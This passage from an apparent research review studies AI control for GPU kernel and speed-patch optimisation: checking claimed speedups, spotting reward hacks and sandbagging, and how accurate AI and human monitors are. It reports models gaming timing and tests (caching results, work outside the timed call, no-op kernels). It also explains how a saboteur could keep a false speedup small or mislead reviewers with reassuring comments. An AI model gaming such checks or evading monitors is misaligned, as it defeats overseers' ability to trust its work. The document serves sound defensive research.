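| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61× | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60× | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57× | 40.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48× | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47× | 40.9% |

Changing the baseline had a larger effect than the hidden tests. It cut at least one model's measured speedup by half or more on 23.6 per cent of the problems, while the hidden tests caught a wrong kernel on 14 per cent. The effects also varied by task. On chains of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. On single operations, where shortcuts are easier, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90. An audit by AI judges later confirmed that shortcuts in four kernels had survived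 both corrections.

The models may be better at writing fast kernels than these figures suggest. The tests date from May 2026, and the models could not revise their code after seeing compiler errors or running times. In the 16-bit bf16 format, where PyTorch's multiplications are fast by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 times PyTorch's speed on the chains of operations. An average that includes kernels slower than PyTorch also understates the benefit to a team that can fall back on PyTorch, because the team would not use those kernels.

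An earlier correction had a similar result. Lange, Sun and colleagues found false speedups of 50 to 120 times in their own KernelBench results, and then introduced the benchmark robust-kbench in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). When they excluded the flawed KernelBench tasks, their average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

The average speedup over correct kernels can also rise without any kernel getting faster. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴, GPT-5.5's average on single operations rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the stricter test removed many slow kernels from the average. A control evaluation would have the same problem if it averaged only over accepted candidates. It should count each rejected candidate at the speed of the fallback.

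The reference implementation is written to be readable, so it is a poor baseline for speed. Lin and colleagues use a separate, optimised program as the baseline. Agarwal and colleagues compare each candidate with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. On that measure, GPT-5.6 wrote kernels with confirmed speedups for 22 of 56 problems, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. *Ask, Don't Equip* also compares its kernels with cuDNN and FlashInfer, two expert-tuned libraries.

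Even a real speedup saves little if the operation takes a small part of the program's running time. Agarwal and colleagues found that two language models spent 80 to 86 per cent of their inference time in library routines that experts had already optimised, which left a realistic overall gain of 1 to 2.5 per cent. The gain for a recommendation system was about 8.6 per cent. A blue team should weight each kernel's speedup by the kernel's share of the running time before deciding how much risk to accept for it.

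### When the clock misses part of the work

A candidate can look fast because some of its work happens before the clock starts or after it stops. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview did this in an evaluation of how well models speed up language-model training. It moved the main computation into a function that ran outside the timed call, so the timed part only looked up the result. Lin and colleagues flagged 589 (14.5 per cent) of their optimising agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some interfered with the timing, while others reused stored results or computed in a less precise format than the task required.

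The main defences do not depend on knowing which trick a candidate will use:

| Defence | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| A separate process for each candidate | Changes to the evaluator's software that affect later candidates |
| Synchronisation before the clock starts and stops | Work still running when the clock stops |
| New input values at new memory addresses for each run | Stored answers |
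| A cleared cache | Data left over from the previous run |
| A locked clock frequency | Changes in the GPU's own speed |
| Alternating runs of the baseline and the candidate | Slow drift in the machine's speed |
| Timing the baseline against itself | Measurement noise that looks like a speedup |

The last defence is an A/A test, which compares two sets of runs of the same program. If they differ by 3 per cent, a 3 per cent speedup is not evidence that the code is faster. Li and colleagues report no speedup when their reference fails this test.

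A separate process protects the evaluator from earlier candidates, but the candidate may still share a process with the code that times it. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the timing functions are unchanged. They also ban using several GPU queues at once, which makes hidden work easier to catch but rules out some legitimate optimisations. The candidate has much less opportunity to interfere if the evaluator writes the code that launches the kernel and accepts only the kernel from the candidate. The safest arrangement for equivalence proofs also requires this.

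Feedback about speed can leak information too. In HPCAgent-Bench, one agent tried to learn about the hidden inputs from its reported times. It gained nothing, because the final grade used different inputs. A blue team should also draw new inputs for the final measurement.

Real use provides one more check, which the candidate could not easily falsify. In the earlier example, the new kernel was supposed to cut a training job from 60 days to 45, so each training step should take 25 per cent less time. Engineers can measure this within hours, using a clock that the kernel cannot access. If the saving does not appear, they should go back to the old kernel and look for the reason.

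### Timing speed patches to whole programs

Whole programs vary more from run to run than kernels do, so alternating runs are particularly useful for speed patches. In *Below the Stopwatch*, Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026) measured 82 changes that AI coding agents had proposed as performance improvements to open-source Python programs. In each round, they ran the old version, the new version and the old version again, and they collected ten timings of each. They called a change faster only if the median time fell by at least 5 per cent and every run of the new version beat every run of the old one. If the two versions were equally fast, ten runs of each would meet the second condition by chance less than once in 180,000 comparisons.

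By this standard, 32 of the 82 changes made the program faster, 28 had no clear effect and 22 made it slower. The sample is small and up to 15 of the changes came from one project, so the shares are only a rough guide. Many of the agents had apparently never checked whether their changes helped, since 57.3 per cent of the 1,343 proposals from which the 82 came supported the claimed speedup with reasoning alone or with nothing.

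The measured speedup also depends on which task the evaluator times. One change made a photo program use ready-made thumbnails. When the thumbnail folder also held 500 unrelated files, the new version took 10.19 seconds instead of 0.90. A saboteur could choose a patch that is fast on the benchmark but slow in cases like this. Sehgal and colleagues had another AI agent write the timed tasks without seeing what the proposal claimed, so the claim could not influence the tasks. Those tasks might still not reflect how people use the program.

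They also recorded what the operating system did during each run. Another change to the same photo program made it 12 per cent faster, supposedly by loading less data at once. But the new version made 3.5 times as many requests to the operating system, used 32 threads instead of 19 and took 32 per cent more processor time, so it might not be faster on a busy server. The patch also changed the program's output in 42 of the 82 cases, so every speed measurement needs a check of the output.

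### What the hardware limit can rule out

Every GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate at which it can move data. Together they set a minimum time for any task:

minimum time = max(operations ÷ arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a GPU can calculate and move data simultaneously. Stanford's lab works through an example for Nvidia's H100, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16. Each of the 4,096² outputs needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions:

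2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations

137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds

The GPU must also read both input matrices and write the result at least once, using two bytes per number:

3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes ≈ 96 MB

96 MB ÷ 3.35 TB per second ≈ 0.03 milliseconds

The multiplication therefore takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. If a candidate is timed at 0.10 milliseconds, either it did not do all the work or the clock missed some of it. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab advises looking closely even at a kernel that exactly reaches the limit, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware.

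The same check shows, without any hidden test, that the ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup isn't real. The GPU must read and write each of the array's roughly 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, which means moving about 12.9 GB in total. The H200 used in that study can move 4.8 TB per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A 374-fold speedup would then require PyTorch to have taken at least a second, but the Stanford lab timed its ReLU task at about 7 milliseconds on the slower H100.

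The limit applies only to the operations it counts, so a correct kernel can beat it by skipping unnecessary ones, such as those on the half of a matrix known to be zero. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' genuine speedups, the kernel computed only the upper triangle of a product, while PyTorch computed everything and discarded the rest. A format with fewer bits also has a higher maximum rate. A result below the limit should therefore lead to an inspection of the code rather than automatic rejection. Budanaz and colleagues combine a hardware limit with other automatic warnings, which together sent only 54 of 10,633 submissions to a person.

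A small enough false speedup passes the check. If PyTorch takes 0.20 milliseconds for the matrix product above, a false speedup of up to about 1.4 times stays within the limit. Agarwal and colleagues investigated their 283-fold softmax kernel because the result was physically impossible, but the speed of the 1.741-fold one gave no reason for suspicion. A saboteur would presumably keep a false speedup small to avoid detection.

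### Scoring kernels against the limit

SOL-ExecBench builds the hardware limit into its score. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for the fastest time that the hardware allows. The benchmark has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models and runs on Nvidia's B200. A program works out the number of operations and bytes from each task's PyTorch code and derives the minimum time. The score is

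S = 1 / (1 + (T − L) / (B − L)),

where T is the candidate's time, B the baseline's time and L the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100. A candidate that also takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches 50 scores 1. A candidate that computes the wrong result scores zero however fast it is.

Lin and colleagues' own agents reached a median score of 0.732, measured against the PyTorch reference. That score means a kernel closed about 63 per cent of the gap between the reference and the limit. A kernel's speedup over PyTorch barely predicted how close it was to the limit (the correlation was 0.10). Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still took more than ten times the minimum time, because the PyTorch version was so slow.

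The limit has weaknesses as a target. It depends only on array sizes, so it ignores savings possible when the data has a special structure. It may also be out of reach in practice, because a GPU slows down when it gets too hot or draws too much power.

### Can anyone tell that a model held back?

A kernel's distance from the hardware limit shows how much faster it might still get. This is more informative than its speedup over the reference, because a deliberately mediocre kernel can easily beat the reference. Suppose the reference takes 1,000 microseconds, the limit is 50 and the model delivers a kernel that takes 250. The kernel is four times as fast as the reference but still takes five times the minimum. The blue team can use this gap to decide which kernels to try optimising again.

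Measuring a kernel's speed does not show why it is slow. An honest model may have missed a better method, or perhaps no practical kernel would be much faster. Models also make mistakes that look like sabotage. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, Gemini 3 Flash rearranged a network's weights in advance to save time. PyTorch's library already handled this with almost no overhead, so the new version ran at about a quarter of PyTorch's speed and used 1.8 times as much memory. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, a model asked to improve a kernel that was 67 times slower than the baseline returned it unchanged.

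Chance can produce very large differences in speedup. Budanaz and colleagues ran the same model 20 times on the same task, and its code ran at between 0.51 and 100 times the baseline's speed because it chose different algorithms on different runs. One slow result is therefore almost no evidence that a model underperformed on purpose. Results on another task varied little, and tasks like that are better for a blue team looking for withheld effort.

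A comparison with other models can show that a faster kernel was possible. If a weaker, trusted model writes a kernel twice as fast as the untrusted model's, the hardware and the task cannot explain the difference. But even the best model often loses on individual tasks, so evaluators should look for a pattern across many tasks. GPT-5.5 had the best average in KernelBench-Verified, but on complete neural networks it beat PyTorch on 32 per cent of the problems, compared with 38 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison also fails if all the models share a weakness or all hold back.

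Human experts are a more independent standard, but they are expensive. Where experts have already written a fast kernel, the blue team can use its speed as a target at no extra cost. However, a model may know the published kernels and do its best only on those, so unpublished ones make a better test. Even if experts and models agree that a kernel could be faster, this does not show that the untrusted model could have written the faster version.

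The most direct evidence of intent would be a difference in effort between two versions of the same task, for example one described as safety research and one as a commercial product. The versions would have to be otherwise identical, and evaluators would need many runs. Budanaz and colleagues calculate that a comparison with one run on each of 40 kernels can detect only differences of about 1.3 to 2 times. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, detecting a 10 per cent loss of speed would take roughly 6 to 43 times as many runs. Even a clear difference could have an innocent cause. When Budanaz and colleagues presented the same tasks as issues in a code repository, which gave no model a reason to hold back, Kimi-K2.7's kernels ran at 0.78 times their previous speed.

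A blue team can reduce the damage from a slow kernel without knowing whether the model made it slow on purpose. It can ask several models for the same kernel, check every candidate and use the fastest one that passes. If the untrusted model writes a slower kernel than it could, the team loses no speed as long as another model matches what the untrusted model could have done. The team still loses speed on tasks where only the untrusted model can write the faster kernel, and on those tasks no other model's result can reveal the loss.

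## How well do AI monitors and human reviewers judge optimised code?

AI monitors and human reviewers can find faults in optimised code that tests miss, but they also flag sound code and often disagree with each other. Most of the evidence comes from AI models looking for reward hacking in kernels that weren't written to deceive a reader. In control research on other kinds of code, monitors have generally caught less when the model writing the code was trying to evade them. A blue team should therefore treat the detection rates below as optimistic.

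### Two AI judges on 453 fast kernels

For KernelBench-Verified, Zhang and colleagues collected 453 kernels that passed every test, including the hidden ones, and still beat PyTorch with TF32 turned on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then independently labelled each kernel as legitimate, a hack or uncertain. Both were given the PyTorch reference, the kernel's source code and its measured speed and memory use.

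| Flagged by | Kernels | What the flags concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges | 6 | 4 real faults and 2 legitimate optimisations, after manual review |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 | Wrong algebra whose errors stayed within the tolerance |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly the handling of NaN and other unusual cases |
| Neither | 405 | No manual review reported |

The judges agreed on 411 of the 453 kernels, mainly because both passed nearly everything. At least one judge flagged 48 kernels, and both flagged only 6 of those.

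If a blue team had rejected only the kernels that both judges flagged, it would have lost 6 kernels here instead of 48, but it would have accepted the 8 that only Claude flagged. If Zhang and colleagues described those 8 correctly, Claude found 12 real faults and GPT-5.5 missed 8 of them, even though GPT-5.5 wrote the fastest kernels in the study.

Some of the 405 kernels that neither judge flagged may also be faulty. Manually checking a random sample would have given an upper limit on the number. For example, if 60 randomly chosen kernels had all proved sound, Zhang and colleagues could have been 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 20 of the 405 (5 per cent) were faulty.

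The clearest of the four confirmed faults was in a kernel by Kimi K2.6 that ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The task combines a 32,768 × 32,768 table of predictions with a list of 32,768 targets, each +1 or −1. The kernel should have applied one target to each column, but it applied one to each row. It returns only the average over about a billion entries, and the test data were random, so the right and wrong versions gave almost the same number.

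The other three faults are more debatable:

- Gemini 3 Flash replaced the calculation of a vector's length with the constant √32. This is correct unless one of the 32 groups that make up the vector is empty.
- Claude Sonnet started a network from zeros where the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps, the starting values hardly affect the output.
- GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that multiplies the numbers in a row one after another and stops once the running product is exactly zero, leaving zeros in the remaining places.

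The judges gave different reasons for flagging the last kernel, and Claude's was wrong. Claude claimed that the kernel would fail on rows of larger numbers, whose product never reaches zero, but on such rows the loop continues to the end. GPT-5.5 correctly explained that the result differs from PyTorch's only if a NaN or an infinity comes after the zero. The kernel is therefore correct for all finite inputs, and it is defective only if the task permits NaNs or infinities. A blue team that counts only verdicts would miss Claude's misreading of the code.

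### The typical false alarm: a loop fixed at 64

The two legitimate kernels that both judges flagged were each written for one size. One of them, by GPT-5.5, processes an array with 64 channels (separate layers of values, like the colours of an image), and its code fixes the loop length at 64. Because the length is fixed in advance, the compiler can write out all 64 steps and keep the intermediate values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

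Both judges correctly objected that the kernel would ignore any channel after the 64th, but the task has exactly 64 channels. The second kernel had a loop fixed at 128 for the same reason, and a human CUDA engineer would probably have fixed both sizes too. Zhang and colleagues had told the judges to consider whether each kernel was correct beyond the tested sizes, which is stricter than the task requires.

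Code that works only at fixed sizes is common enough that a monitor treating it as suspicious would raise many false alarms. Shah and Shrestha examined 213 AI-written CUDA kernels from a public archive and found 43 that failed a requirement unrelated to numerical precision, 37 of them because they worked only at fixed sizes. The monitor would flag about 17 per cent of the kernels examined for that reason alone.

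However, the blue team can't just tell the monitor to ignore code that depends on size, because the false 374-fold speedup on ReLU also came from code that checked for the exact test size. That code skipped the calculation at that size, whereas the loop fixed at 64 performs the full calculation. The blue team should therefore give the monitor a list of permitted sizes and ask whether the kernel computes the whole function at each one. The calling program can send every other size to the reference.

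### Judges in the training of kernel-writing models

Developers also use AI judges while training models to write kernels, because a hack that earns a reward is likely to become more common. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe six hacks that they saw while training GPT-5 to write Triton kernels:

| Hack | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls PyTorch's own routine |
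| Identity kernel | Calls PyTorch's routine, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Uses a custom kernel to add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

The first stage is an automatic analysis of the source code. It lists the submission's custom kernels, then starts at the program's entry point and follows every name the code mentions until it finds nothing new. If this search reaches no custom kernel, the submission earns no reward. The analysis takes little compute and rejects any submission whose only custom kernel is defined but never referenced. But one reachable kernel is enough to pass, so a submission that calls one kernel and never references another goes on to the next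 stage. Because the analysis does not run the code, it would probably also count a kernel as reachable if it is called only in a branch that never runs.

GPT-5 then judges the submissions that pass. Its instructions describe the known hacks, but it can also report kinds not described there. Tehrani and colleagues give no error rate for the judge, so it is unclear how many hacks still earned a reward.

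A blue team could use the same two-stage design, but with two changes. First, it would have to withhold the explanation that the kernel-writing model can receive when the judge detects a hack during development. Explaining what gave the hack away and how to avoid it is useful for teaching an honest model, but it would help an untrusted model learn what the monitor detects. Second, it would have to replace the judge, which is the model Tehrani and colleagues started with before their extra training. In a control evaluation, the monitor should be a trusted model, preferably one without the untrusted model's blind spots.

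Most of these six hacks still return the right answer, because PyTorch does the actual computation. They matter to someone paying for a faster kernel, but otherwise do little harm. A judge that is good at spotting them may still miss a wrong index or a missing barrier.

SOL-ExecBench (Lin et al.) uses a model to read every submission before it runs. A person also reads any submission that might become the new baseline, because agents sometimes find hacks that the automatic checks don't cover. Some submissions included ready-made machine code, which can't be assessed by reading the source. A blue team can avoid this problem by accepting only readable source code and compiling it itself.

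### Judging speed patches with GSO's detector

GSO is a benchmark of 102 tasks in which a model must speed up part of a well-known Python project. Its cheating detector checks patches that have passed the tests. It gives GPT-5 the tests, a human expert's patch for the same task, the model's patch and a set of rules for what counts as cheating. GPT-5 judges the patch several times, and the detector uses the majority verdict.

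Reading a patch can reveal a bug that tests miss. One program could fetch rows of data much faster if the requested row numbers were consecutive, so it first had to check whether they were. The model's patch checked only the first, middle and last numbers. In the request 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, all three have the expected values, so the program returns row 3 instead of row 7. The tests used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, which almost never produce this pattern, but a careful reader can see that the patch doesn't check the other numbers.

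GSO's team tuned the rules by checking hundreds of flagged patches by hand. The detector appears to have no published error rate, and checking flagged patches cannot show how many hacks it misses.

The best outside evidence comes from *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combined GSO's detector with one from another benchmark, SWE-fficiency. The SWE-fficiency detector looks for code that behaves differently when it is being timed. On its own, it missed the most common hack, which was to store a result on the first timed run and return it on later runs. GSO's detector was better at catching this.

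On 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, a simple agent that received only timing feedback appeared to match the human expert on 62. The combined detector flagged 18 of those 62 patches, 14 of them for storing results or something similar. Deng and colleagues then gave the agent a script that timed only the first run, so that storing a result no longer helped, and the number of flagged patches fell to three. This suggests that most of the original flags were right. It also shows that fixing the measurement removed far more hacks than it left for a judge to catch.

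The share of flagged patches varied widely between models. On GSO, GPT-5.1 matched the expert with 45 patches when it used Deng and colleagues' full system, and the detector flagged 5 of them. It flagged 6 of 10 for Kimi-K2, an older open model, in a standard setup. These samples are small, but a monitor's flag rate on one model's code is clearly a poor guide to its rate on another's.

Majority voting corrects only some of a judge's mistakes. If five independent readers each had an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault, a majority would notice it 94 per cent of the time. But five answers from the same model are not independent, because a model that lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault will probably miss it every time.

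### How often AI judges are wrong

Lange and colleagues tested AI judges on kernels. They tuned a separate set of instructions for each of three kinds of fault, and used the judges to decide which kernels to run on a GPU. The judges were right about compilation errors 82 per cent of the time, about memory access 80 per cent and about numerical correctness 73 per cent. These results date from 2025, and newer models probably do better. Accuracy is also a poor measure when faults are rare, because if one kernel in 100 is defective, a judge that passes everything is 99 per cent accurate.

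Judges have done better on ordinary programming problems. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 contest problems in a setup that made cheating easy. They then compared the verdicts of several AI judges with human verdicts on 308 submissions, 12 of which involved reward hacking. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. Keeping some of the tests hidden added little to what the judges found.

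Those results are probably too favourable for optimised code. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 suspicious submissions by hand, spot-checked others and assumed the rest were honest, so they could have overlooked hacks that no method flagged. On the few problems with a faulty specification, GPT-5 made two false alarms and missed two hacks. Gabor and colleagues also expect larger programs to be harder to judge. They point out that storing answers in advance can be either a legitimate optimisation or a way to cheat a test. Monitors will often have to make that distinction in performance work.

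Gabor and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which found a false-alarm rate of 4.6 per cent and a miss rate of 16.7 per cent on more complex tasks.

The choice of monitor also matters. *RH-Detect* (2026) compares six models as detectors of reward hacking, though not specifically in kernels. It measures how often each model gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest response. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, did so 96 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Nano 82 per cent. At the common threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 Nano also flagged 35 per cent of the honest responses. The stronger detectors did worst on hacks that exploit the test environment, a familiar problem in performance work, although the sample of these was small. A trusted model is usually a weaker one, so a blue team should measure its false-alarm rate before relying on it.

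### How well people review kernels

No published study appears to have measured how many planted faults expert reviewers find in GPU kernels. The nearest evidence is how often reviewers agree. In KernelAudit, by Li and colleagues, two human reviewers disagreed on 29 of the 120 candidates they reviewed.

| Question | Agreement on 120 candidates | Agreement on 330 further candidates |
|---|---|---|
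| Are the outputs correct? | 90.8% | 95.2% |
| Did the candidate leave its core work to a library without declaring it? | 80.0% | 81.2% |
| Is the timing honest? | 96.7% | 99.4% |

Unlike most reviewers, they could run the code as well as read it, but they still disagreed on whether the outputs were correct for 11 of the 120 candidates. In each case, at least one reviewer was wrong unless the task itself was unclear. Reviewers who only read the code would probably disagree more often.

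The high agreement on timing shows little about the reviewers' skill. Both judged the timing honest in nearly every case, so they would have agreed most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On the 120 candidates it was 0.74 for correctness and 0.58 for library use, but about zero for timing. There is therefore no evidence that both reviewers would have found a subtle timing fault in one of these kernels.

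Most of the disagreement about library use probably came from the rules, under which reviewers had to decide whether a candidate had openly declared what it left to a library. Descriptions were often vague. A blue team can reduce such disagreement by listing in advance the library calls it allows.

People can also find faults that an automatic check misses. The reference for one task always returns zeros, and a candidate returned a stored block of zeros. KernelAudit's automatic audit was inconclusive. When the reviewers ran the candidate again from a fresh start, it returned nothing, because it had not yet stored an answer. Reviewers of sabotaged code should also try running it in slightly different ways.

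The reviewers did not judge intent. A saboteur who expects human review could choose a fault that looks like routine tuning and describe it in reassuring comments. Agreement between the reviewers would then be weaker evidence that they are right, because the same comment could mislead both.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms if defective kernels are rare. Suppose 1 kernel in 100 is defective, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of defective kernels and 5 per cent of sound ones. These rates are close to METR's. Out of 10,000 kernels:

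- 100 are defective, and the monitor flags 80 of them;
- 9,900 are sound, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

The monitor therefore raises 575 flags, of which 80 are correct:

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14 per cent

About six in every seven flags are false alarms. The other 20 defective kernels are among the 9,425 that the monitor does not flag.

With the detection rate fixed at 80 per cent, the result depends strongly on the other two numbers:

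| Share of kernels that are defective | Sound kernels flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% (GPT-5 Nano's rate) | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 1% | 45% |
| 8.6% | 5% | 60% |

The last row uses the share of AI-written kernels that DIRIGO found to be faulty even though they had passed random tests. If ordinary bugs are that common, most flags will identify real faults, but most of those faults will be accidental.

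A low share of correct flags may be acceptable if flags are quick to check. If an expert needs an hour for each of the 575 flagged kernels, the team spends about seven hours for every defective kernel it finds. That is easier to justify for a kernel that will run in a large training job than for one that saves a few minutes. Rejecting all flagged kernels without a check takes no expert time, but replacing 5 per cent of kernels with the reference code can cut a 100-fold overall speedup to about 17-fold.

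The share of correct flags in an experiment also doesn't carry over to real use. If a red team sabotages half of its kernels, 94 per cent of the same monitor's flags will be correct. Experimenters should report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, so that a developer can recalculate the share of correct flags for a realistic proportion of defective kernels.

### What else the monitor should see

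Besides the source code, a monitor can use the reference implementation, a proof attempt, a record of how the program ran, or an explanation from the model that wrote the code. No published experiment appears to measure how much each of these improves a monitor's accuracy on kernels, but the cases above suggest what they would add.

With a reference, the monitor can test a suspicion. For example, the kernel that applied its targets to rows instead of columns can be tested on a table of two rows and two columns. The task computes 1 − prediction × target for each entry, replaces negative results with zero, and averages the results. In this example, both rows of predictions are (1, 0) and the targets are +1 and −1.

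- Applied to columns, the targets give (0, 1) in both rows, so the average is 0.5.
- Applied to rows, they give (0, 1) and (2, 1), so the average is 1.

A test with four chosen numbers exposes a fault that tests with a billion random numbers missed, and the same pattern exposes it at full size. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a model read each kernel, work out how it might fail and write inputs to test for those failures. This would also resolve many false alarms. For example, running the kernel with the fixed loop on 64 channels would show that it gives the right answer at the only size it has to handle.

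If a kernel has an equivalence proof, the monitor can concentrate on what the proof leaves out, such as rounding, the kernel's speed and the code that launches it. It should also check the proof's assumptions. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of LARK, point out that Volta compares a kernel with another low-level kernel, which must itself be correct. If the proof attempt fails because the tool finds a data race or an input on which the results differ, the monitor knows where to look. If the attempt merely runs out of time, the kernel may well be sound, and the monitor should not treat the failure as strong evidence against it.

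A profiler records which parts of a program run and how long each takes. It would quickly expose a ghost optimisation, because the custom kernel would not appear in the record. Li and colleagues tested a simple rule that flags a candidate if its own kernels account for half the running time or less. Among the candidates the rule could classify, it caught all 33 that had left their core work to a library without declaring it, but it also wrongly flagged 48 others. Their own audit, which also tests whether the final output depends on the library call, caught 29 with 14 false alarms. The profiler is therefore more useful for choosing which candidates to examine than for rejecting them. It also can't reveal wrong values, since a kernel that reads the wrong target takes about as long as one that reads the right one.

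Raw profiler records are long, so Deng and colleagues had a separate model summarise them for their coding agent. A blue team could do the same for its monitor, but it should run the profiler itself and use a trusted model for the summary.

The blue team can require the untrusted model to justify every important difference between its code and the reference. For the kernel that used the constant √32, an honest explanation would be that each of the 32 groups has length 1. The monitor could then check whether a group can be empty and test that case. For the loop fixed at 64, the model could cite the line of the task that sets the number of channels, which would clear up the false alarm.

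An untrusted model can also write a persuasive explanation for a fault. The monitor should therefore test each claim in the explanation and give no credit for claims it cannot check. As a precaution, the monitor can score the code both before and after it sees the explanation. If the score improves although no test or proof supports the explanation, a person should review the kernel. The monitor should also explain its own verdicts, because Claude's mistaken reason for flagging the running-product kernel is known only because Zhang and colleagues asked for one.

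## How should a control experiment on performance tasks be designed?

A control experiment on fast code needs honest kernels from the untrusted model, kernels with defects planted by fixed rules, and defective kernels that a red team chooses with the safeguards in mind. Experimenters use the honest kernels to measure how much speed is lost to the safeguards, and the defective ones to measure how much harm gets past them. The blue team improves its checks over several rounds and is then tested on a final set of tasks and defects it has never seen. Researchers have already tried most of these parts separately.

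### Choose tasks with sound references and room for speed

A task is useless if its reference is too unstable to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring the Checker* (Du et al.) identifies two such tasks in KernelBench. When the official reference code is run in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the outputs differ by more than the benchmark's tolerance at 352 positions in one task and 9,379 in the other. Nobody could tell sabotage from ordinary rounding error on these tasks. Experimenters should therefore compare every reference's outputs in both formats before they adopt a task.

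The task must also leave room for a real speedup. If the best existing code takes only 1.1 times the hardware minimum, even a perfect kernel would save just 9 per cent of the running time, so a blue team could reject everything and lose little. The loss becomes large enough to matter on tasks where the best existing code takes at least twice the minimum, because a perfect kernel would then save at least half the running time.

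The mix of tasks strongly affects the result. When Du and colleagues planted small changes in whole neural networks, KernelBench's standard inputs missed 90 per cent of them in VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, but only 11 per cent in ResNet-18, which rescales its values between layers. Some of the missed changes may be harmless, but an experiment on just one of these networks would still give a misleading miss rate. A control experiment should include single operations, fused operations and whole networks, and report results for each. Speed patches to whole programs belong in a separate group because their references are weaker.

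The best source of tasks is the developer's own backlog of slow code, because evidence from one control setting may transfer poorly to a real deployment (*Simulated Control Evals*, 2026).

### Define harm before the first run

For each property at risk, from correct values to honest effort, the teams need a written rule for when a candidate counts as defective. The defect rate in *KernelMutate*, by the group behind KernelAudit, depends heavily on this rule. The study ran several sets of tests on 548 AI-written kernels that had passed five random tests. In 32-bit arithmetic, which the study took as standard, 136 of them (25 per cent) failed. Another 362 failed only on 16-bit inputs, nearly always because they would not run, and nobody had established that they needed to accept such inputs. Counting these as defective too raises the rate to 91 per cent.

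Experimenters should fix these rules, and every numerical threshold, before they see any results. Li and colleagues froze KernelAudit's thresholds and check them against a digital fingerprint, which would expose a later change. The fingerprint does not show that the thresholds were set before the results came in, so experimenters should also give their rules in advance to someone outside both teams.

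Withheld effort needs a measurable definition too. A kernel could count as deliberately slow if it takes at least 1.5 times as long to run as a version the red team already has. In an experiment, the red team can give that faster version to an independent judge, although nobody would have it in real use.

The judge also settles disputes. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes how a developer could argue that a model with hidden harmful aims still could not do serious harm. It proposes that the judge decide whether the harm is serious enough, whether the planned test would reveal it, and whether the attack is fair. For kernels, the hardest question will often be whether the test would reveal the harm, because a rounding error can be a defect in one application and harmless in another.

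The rules should also set a maximum miss rate for each kind of harm. A developer might accept 20 per cent for slow code but only 1 per cent for code that opens a network connection.

### Use honest runs to set the alarm

The untrusted model first does every task several times with ordinary instructions. The blue team runs its checks on the resulting kernels, records the monitor's suspicion scores, and picks the threshold that flags a chosen share of these honest kernels.

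With 1,000 honest kernels and a target false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, the blue team sets the threshold at the 20th-highest score. It can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is between about 1.2 and 3 per cent. With only 100 honest kernels and the threshold at the second-highest score, the range is about 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. Both ranges assume that the kernels are independent, so the estimate would be much less precise with 1,000 kernels for ten tasks than with 1,000 kernels for 200 tasks.

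The blue team must fix the threshold before it sees any scores for the red team's code. Otherwise it could pick whichever threshold happened to separate the two groups best, and the measured detection rate would be too high.

### Plant defects by rule

Mutation testing is the easiest way to get known defects. A program takes a correct kernel and makes one small change, such as deleting a barrier or ending a loop one step early. The experimenters know what is wrong and where, so they can score any check on whether it catches the defect.

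Du and colleagues applied 124 such rules to correct CUDA kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks and got 10,303 changed versions. Some versions did not compile and others behaved exactly like the original, so the researchers counted a version only if they had found a valid input on which it gave a wrong result. This left 7,384 versions. KernelBench's standard test, which uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 10⁻², missed 16.9 per cent of them.

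| Kind of planted defect | Number counted | Missed by the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, such as plus for minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Wrong array position | 749 | 14.4% |
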